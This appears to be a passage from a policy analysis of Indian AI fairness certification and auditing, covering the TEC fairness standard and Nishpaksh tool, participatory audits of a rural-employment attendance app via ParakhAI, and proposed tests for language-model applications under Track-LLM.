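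The German Credit dataset, which classes borrowers as good or bad risks, gives a more worrying result. The index for sex was 0.104, a narrow failure. After Agarwal and colleagues rebalanced the training data and retrained the model, it fell to 0.086, a pass. However, they had calculated two of the five metrics on the training data, and rebalancing automatically gave those two perfect scores. Two of the three metrics that describe the model's predictions got worse. The gap in true positive rates grew from 0.068 to 0.089, and the gap in false positive rates from 0.133 to 0.167. The third, AOD, improved only because the two gaps now had opposite signs and partly cancelled out. On those three metrics alone, the index would have risen from 0.104 to 0.112.

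A single Fairness Score can also hide a problem with one group. A model with an index of 0.2 for caste, twice the suggested limit, and 0 for sex, age, religion and region would pass with a Fairness Score of 0.91. A useful certificate would therefore list every index and metric. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could choose the attributes, or the privileged and unprivileged groups, to get a favourable result.

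### Self-certification and outside audit

The standard allows both self-assessment and independent audit (OpenGov Asia, 2024), and Nishpaksh supports both. The 2022 paper argues for independent audit because many organisations that buy AI have neither the money nor the skill to test it, and have little reason to trust a developer's claims. It proposes that a designated agency test each system, issue the certificate, and repeat the test periodically, because systems change in use. If a developer refuses to share its training data, the agency would skip the checks on that data and state on the certificate that it had done so.

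In *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment and Rating* (2023), BSA, a software industry lobby group whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, asked TEC to endorse self-assessment instead of third-party audits. It argued that AI auditors had no agreed criteria and no professional body to train or discipline them, and that they might misuse the sensitive data they received. The concern about data is reasonable. But a lack of agreed criteria weakens self-assessment at least as much, because a company that can choose among metrics will be tempted to choose the ones it passes. A developer's own report might be enough to find bugs in a loan model, but a buyer or a rejected applicant needs someone else to choose the metrics.

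The people who built the tool also have ties to the standard. Avinash Agarwal, a senior TEC official, co-wrote the 2022 paper that introduced the index, the 2025 account of the standard and the Nishpaksh paper. BSA addressed its comments on the draft to him. Despite his expertise, the Nishpaksh paper defines the index differently from the 2022 paper and calls the baseline fairest when its own table shows otherwise. An independent statistician could have found both problems quickly using the table. Before anybody relies on Nishpaksh's reports, TEC could ask a team that was not involved in the standard to run the tool on models with known biases, ideally using Indian data.

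### Certificates and the telecom regulator

No AI system appears to have received a certificate under the standard yet. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) says only that its procedures and templates could "potentially" facilitate certification. The same paper reports that a study group of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, has listed the two scores in a draft recommendation on testing voice chatbots, so the scores may be used more widely than the certificates.

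A certificate based on Nishpaksh would for now cover only models that work on tables of data, such as the bank's loan model, and not the bank's chatbot or a crowd-monitoring camera. Prakash and colleagues plan to add support for text and images. The 2025 proposals for extending the standard suggest methods such as swapping "he" and "she" in a text to see whether a model's performance changes, or using heat maps to check whether an image model relies on irrelevant features. Certifiers who used heat maps would face the problem of unfaithful explanations.

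Demand for certificates could come from public buyers. *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (2022), which proposes separate checklists for each stage of an AI system's life, suggests that agencies could make fairness ratings a condition of purchase. Sector regulators could also require them, and BSA objected that the draft standard envisaged such requirements.

The most likely place for such a requirement is the telecom regulator's draft guidelines of 30 October 2026. They would have telecom companies adopt board-approved AI policies, classify their AI systems by risk and report serious incidents, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) reports that companies would also be responsible for AI they buy from vendors. That would give operators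 a good reason to ask vendors for fairness certificates.

However, news reports on the draft do not mention the TEC standard. According to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), the regulator says it aims to apply the national AI governance guidelines, which include fairness as a principle, consistently across the sector. Comments closed on 27 November 2026, so the final text could still refer to the standard.

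## Auditing with citizens and testing language-model applications

A fairness certificate covers a model, but people deal with whole services, which also depend on phones, networks and officials. ParakhAI and Track-LLM are the two projects for examining AI systems where people use them. CivicDataLab wants the people affected by a system to help audit it through ParakhAI, but ParakhAI's published software has roles only for developers and auditors. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and TEC have announced five criteria for Track-LLM but have not released any tests.

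### What CivicDataLab planned and what it has published

CivicDataLab is an Indian organisation that uses data, technology and social science to strengthen civic engagement. Its *ParakhAI* project page is mainly about high-risk decision systems, which affect the benefits, punishments or opportunities people receive. CivicDataLab argues that these systems can discriminate by religion, race, caste, gender or place of birth, and that citizens need a way to report unfair treatment.

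The proposed framework is a repeating cycle of public consultation, development, deployment and assessment. The affected groups would take part throughout. Their involvement matters most during consultation, because an audit of a finished system usually comes too late for them to object to its purpose and not just its errors.

CivicDataLab also distinguishes formal participation, which is part of governance and law, from informal participation, which binds nobody. For example, a borrower participates formally if she has a legal right to a hearing, and informally if a bank invites her to a workshop but can ignore what she says. CivicDataLab writes that its framework "will enforce" the cycle, but the framework is voluntary, so it can offer only informal participation for now.

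The public code looks rather different from the plan. CivicDataLab's *Parakh AI Frontend*, which describes the part of the software that users see, presents ParakhAI as a platform for evaluating models, creating sets of prompts and running "expert-led evaluations". It lists a dashboard for the makers of AI systems, tools to create evaluations and manage test cases, and screens for auditors to review their assignments, but no role for citizens and no way to report a harm. CivicDataLab doesn't appear to have published the server software or any audit results.

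Auditors can test a chatbot with prompts and test cases by sending it questions and judging the answers, but many of the systems that CivicDataLab set out to examine take no prompts. For example, a system that decides who gets a pension works from records, and the people it harms notice that a payment is missing.

An Indian evaluation of chatbots had citizens both write prompts and act as auditors, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. The team first asked civil society groups what people would want to know about subjects such as health, education and farming. Data workers from Karya, who knew the local languages and cultures, then helped build a larger set of queries, and community evaluators judged the answers. The project covered 11 languages, with more than 25,000 queries and 100,000 manual evaluations. CivicDataLab may be considering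 something similar, since its *CivicSabha 2.0* reports that it held a roundtable on participatory evaluation with Karya.

Even in that evaluation, the project team defined the criteria, which is a common limit on participation. *To be truly participative*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports on a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, the vast majority of which consulted communities on narrow implementation details and gave them no real power to decide.

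### An attendance app that can cut people's pay

India's rural employment guarantee pays villagers for unskilled manual work. Since January 2023, supervisors at almost all worksites have had to photograph the workers twice a day with the National Mobile Monitoring System app and upload the pictures with a time and location. Under a July 2025 rule, workers got half a day's pay if only one photo was uploaded and nothing if there was none, according to *Two Photos or No Pay*, an opinion piece in The Wire by Chakradhar Buddha of the research group LibTech India.

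A new scheme, VB-G RAM G, replaced the old one on 1 July 2026. It requires face authentication, with exceptions for poor signal and faulty devices, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). By late September it had 108.8 million active workers, who earned an average of Rs 283 a day, according to IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). There is no sign that CivicDataLab plans to audit the app, though the app clearly fits the definition of a high-risk system.

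Suppose an auditor tests only the face-matching model and finds that it accepts 99% of genuine workers both in hill villages and on the plains. The equal opportunity difference, one of the metrics in Nishpaksh, is therefore zero. Suppose also that 10% of uploads fail in the hills, where the signal is weak, and 1% fail on the plains. A photo then counts 89.1% of the time in the hills (0.99 × 0.90) and 98.0% of the time on the plains. If each photo is still worth half a day's pay, hill workers lose about Rs 31 a day and plains workers about Rs 6. If most of the hill workers belong to tribal communities, the system pays tribal workers less for the same work, even though the model shows no disparity on this metric.

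The metric is correct for the photos that reached the model. To find the 8.9-point gap, an auditor also needs to know how many people were at each site, which a failed upload may leave unrecorded. Article 14's *NREGA Workers Are Losing Wages Because Of Mandatory App Attendance* describes a worker whom the app showed as present for only four days. She could prove the difference because her supervisor had also kept a paper roll, which showed nine.

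Official figures would not have revealed this problem. In *Discrepancies in NMMS App* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the Ministry of Rural Development said that the app had recorded 95.59% of attendance so far that financial year and that the government knew of no lost wages. That figure is probably a share of all recorded attendance, in which case it leaves out any days of work that nobody managed to record.

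The ministry also reported only 95 complaints on the national grievance portal. None came from Jharkhand, although a supervisor there told IndiaSpend in 2023 that wages had been pending for 18 days because she had no signal (*Flawed MGNREGS Attendance App Impacts Workers' Pay*). Only one came from Andhra Pradesh, where tribal protesters later marched against the face app and demanded better connectivity (Aruna, 2026, *Tribal Stage Padayatra Against Face App for VB-G Ram G*). People without a reliable phone signal are unlikely to complain through an online portal.

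Workers and supervisors can also report harms that attendance records don't show. One supervisor told IndiaSpend that she had borrowed nearly Rs 7,000 for a phone and then heard that it might not support the app. Buddha writes that officials in the Nallamala forest stopped offering work because they feared having to cover wages when the app failed.

Local knowledge can also improve testing of the model. In Telangana, the face app failed to recognise a man who had shaved his head for a religious rite, according to Asianet Newsable's *Facial Recognition Fail?*. Offering hair at temples is common in the region, so almost any resident could have suggested testing for this.

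Attendance may also be the wrong thing to measure. The old scheme paid most workers by the amount of work they did, so those who finished early could leave, but the app made them stay for the second photo. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a similar problem in American healthcare, where an algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs instead of their medical needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others with comparable illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who set a system's goals and who can contest its results, whereas an auditor who starts with the accuracy of the face matcher accepts the ministry's goal without questioning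 it.

The government does have a real problem. In August 2026, Webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026) reported more than 200,000 duplicated photos in a single district. Workers can also help here, because they know who was at the site. Reetika Khera, an economist quoted by IndiaSpend, suggests keeping the attendance roll at the worksite, where genuine workers can spot false names.

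Testimony also has weaknesses, because a worker who knows that her wages are missing may not know why. Wages were often late before the app existed, and payments can also fail because of errors in linking identity numbers to bank accounts. An audit could separate these causes by keeping a paper attendance roll at, say, 50 randomly chosen worksites for a month. Each worker would sign it daily, and the auditors would compare it with the app's records and the wages workers received.

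### From finding a harm to fixing it

It is hard to say how much more an audit finds when affected people take part, because there are few outside audits of any kind to compare. In *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, Magaard (2026) counts fewer than twenty published outside audits of deployed systems across Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific in ten years. The Eticas Foundation, which has developed a method for auditing in partnership with vulnerable communities, says most proposals for outside audits involve only the auditors and developers.

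The outside audits that exist have found serious faults. Magaard reports that models scored populations absent from their training data and that bias persisted after developers removed sensitive attributes. Developers also chose targets because they were easy to predict, not because they were the right thing to measure, much as happened with the healthcare algorithm.

Auditors can't always get the records they need or publish what they find. Buddha used India's right-to-information law to ask for documents about the attendance app's pilot, and the ministry replied that it had no information. Months later, evidence emerged of a pilot at a single site, according to the Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India*. Two of the national audits that Magaard describes, one of a child-welfare risk model and one of a system for matching people to jobs, are complete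 but haven't been released.

Publicity doesn't guarantee a remedy either. The Hindu reported that at a meeting with about 60 activists, officials accepted that patchy internet could cause problems and that nobody regularly checked the photos. The ministry has since let supervisors record attendance offline and moved the power to grant exemptions from district to block level, closer to the worksites. In July 2025 it also ordered village councils to check every photo, but according to The Wire it gave them no extra staff. In October 2026 it launched a more secure version of the app with technical help from IIT Madras, an engineering university, according to Odisha Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026). The added security may stop fraud, but it may not help workers whose uploads fail.

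The new scheme offers an opportunity for formal participation because village councils must hold weekly disclosure meetings. The scheme's public disclosures include attendance rolls and payments, so workers could use the meetings to compare the app's records with their own. CivicDataLab could design a simple form for reporting differences. The form would have to work on paper or by voice in local languages, because CivicDataLab lists language, digital literacy and smartphone access among the obstacles to participation.

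Somebody would also have to pay for the audits. Magaard argues that the main shortage is funding, not skill, because nobody is required or paid to hold deployed systems to account. The IndiaAI grant pays for a toolkit, so if Magaard is right, ParakhAI will make little difference unless a government department or a charity also pays people to use it. At CivicDataLab's event in February 2026, Abhineet Nayyar of the non-profit IT for Change raised a related problem, the limits of relying on organisations to declare risks voluntarily. According to IT for Change's *Civic Data Sabha 2.0*, he said transparency alone would not be enough and institutions must actively include affected people in design and assessment.

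### Why Track-LLM tests the application

Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham's *TRACK-LLM* starts from the premise that the same language model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. Its example is an organisation that builds a writing assistant, an educational tutor and a health-information assistant on one model.

Suppose someone asks each of them how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kg. At 15 mg per kilogram, a usual dose, the answer is 180 mg. A novelist might ask the writing assistant this question, and a mistake would matter little. A pupil might ask the tutor as part of an arithmetic exercise, and a good tutor would help the pupil work it out instead of giving the answer.

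In the health assistant, the question probably comes from a parent holding a bottle of syrup, and "180 mg" is correct but not enough. The child needs 7.5 ml if the syrup contains 120 mg in 5 ml, but that volume is about twice the intended dose if the syrup contains 250 mg in 5 ml. A good assistant would ask about the syrup's strength and any earlier doses. On a test of the model's knowledge, "180 mg" would get full marks in all three cases.

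Amrita points out that the application may also combine the model with search systems, private databases, other software and human staff, which a test of the model doesn't cover. If the health assistant retrieves an outdated guideline, a better model may summarise it more fluently without correcting it.

### Turning five criteria into tests

Amrita lists five criteria, which come from reports of what the government told Parliament. Amrita has not published a way to measure any of them. The tests in the table are suggestions for the health assistant, not the project's method.

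| Criterion | What it covers | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Whether someone can track the application's inputs, outputs and operation | Pick 100 past answers at random and try to recover the question, the model version, the instructions and the documents behind each one |
| Transparency | Whether people can understand how the system behaves and what its limits are | Show users the app's notices, then ask them what it can't do and when they should see a doctor; count the correct answers |
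| Risk assessment | Whether the developer has identified the risks of this particular use | Have the developer list possible harms before a trial, then calculate what share of the harmful errors in the trial were on the list |
| Contextual understanding | Whether the system takes account of the situation in which someone asks | Change one fact that should alter the answer, such as the child's weight, then one that should not, such as the spelling; count the wrong responses to each |
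| Knowledge validation | Whether the information is reliable | Have doctors check every factual claim against a current guideline, and count dangerous errors separately from harmless ones |

Some of these tests could mislead if evaluators chose the easy version. A developer can satisfy a transparency checklist with a notice that nobody reads, so the test in the table involves asking users what they understood. A traceability test could also mislead, because a complete log records which document the assistant used but not whether that document was right.

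The acceptable error rate depends on the application. If evaluators find no dangerous answers to 300 randomly chosen questions, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. That might be good enough for a writing assistant, but a health assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day could still give almost 100 dangerous answers daily. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, doctors would need to check about 30,000 answers and find no dangerous ones.

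Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer to a question 5% of the time, asking once will miss it 19 times out of 20. Evaluators would have to ask about 60 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Any change to the model, its instructions or its documents could make the results outdated.

Singapore's media and communications authority, IMDA, has published the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that draws on real-world testing by over 30 companies. Since Track-LLM's official aim is to fill gaps in existing tests, a comparison with the Singapore kit would be a useful first publication. Indian languages are one place to look for gaps, since an assistant that asks about the bottle in English may not ask in Malayalam.

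Track-LLM was still under development in August 2026. Amrita warns readers not to treat it as certification or approval of any model or application, and promises to add documents, tools and research as they become available. Neither Amrita nor TEC appears to have released any since.

### Who supplies the evidence and who can act on it

Who can best spot an AI system's errors depends on the system. A rural worker knows that she spent the day at the site and didn't get paid, but a parent who gets the wrong dose from a chatbot probably won't realise it. Finding that error takes a doctor or a pharmacist, so the "expert-led" evaluations in ParakhAI's software would suit health advice much better than they would suit the attendance app.

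If workers could set the criteria for auditing the app, they would probably care more about whether they are paid for the days they worked than about how accurately it matches faces. CivicDataLab's plan would let them set the criteria, but its software doesn't yet. For Track-LLM, the institutions have set the criteria themselves. Doctors or patients might want to add others, such as whether the assistant sends people to a clinic soon enough.

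Neither project gives anyone the power to make an operator change its system. The company behind a health assistant has good reason to fix dangerous answers before launch, but the rural development ministry has less to lose when a worker goes unpaid. By July 2025, officials had closed 57 of the 95 complaints about the attendance app, and the ministry did not tell Parliament how many of those workers had received their money.
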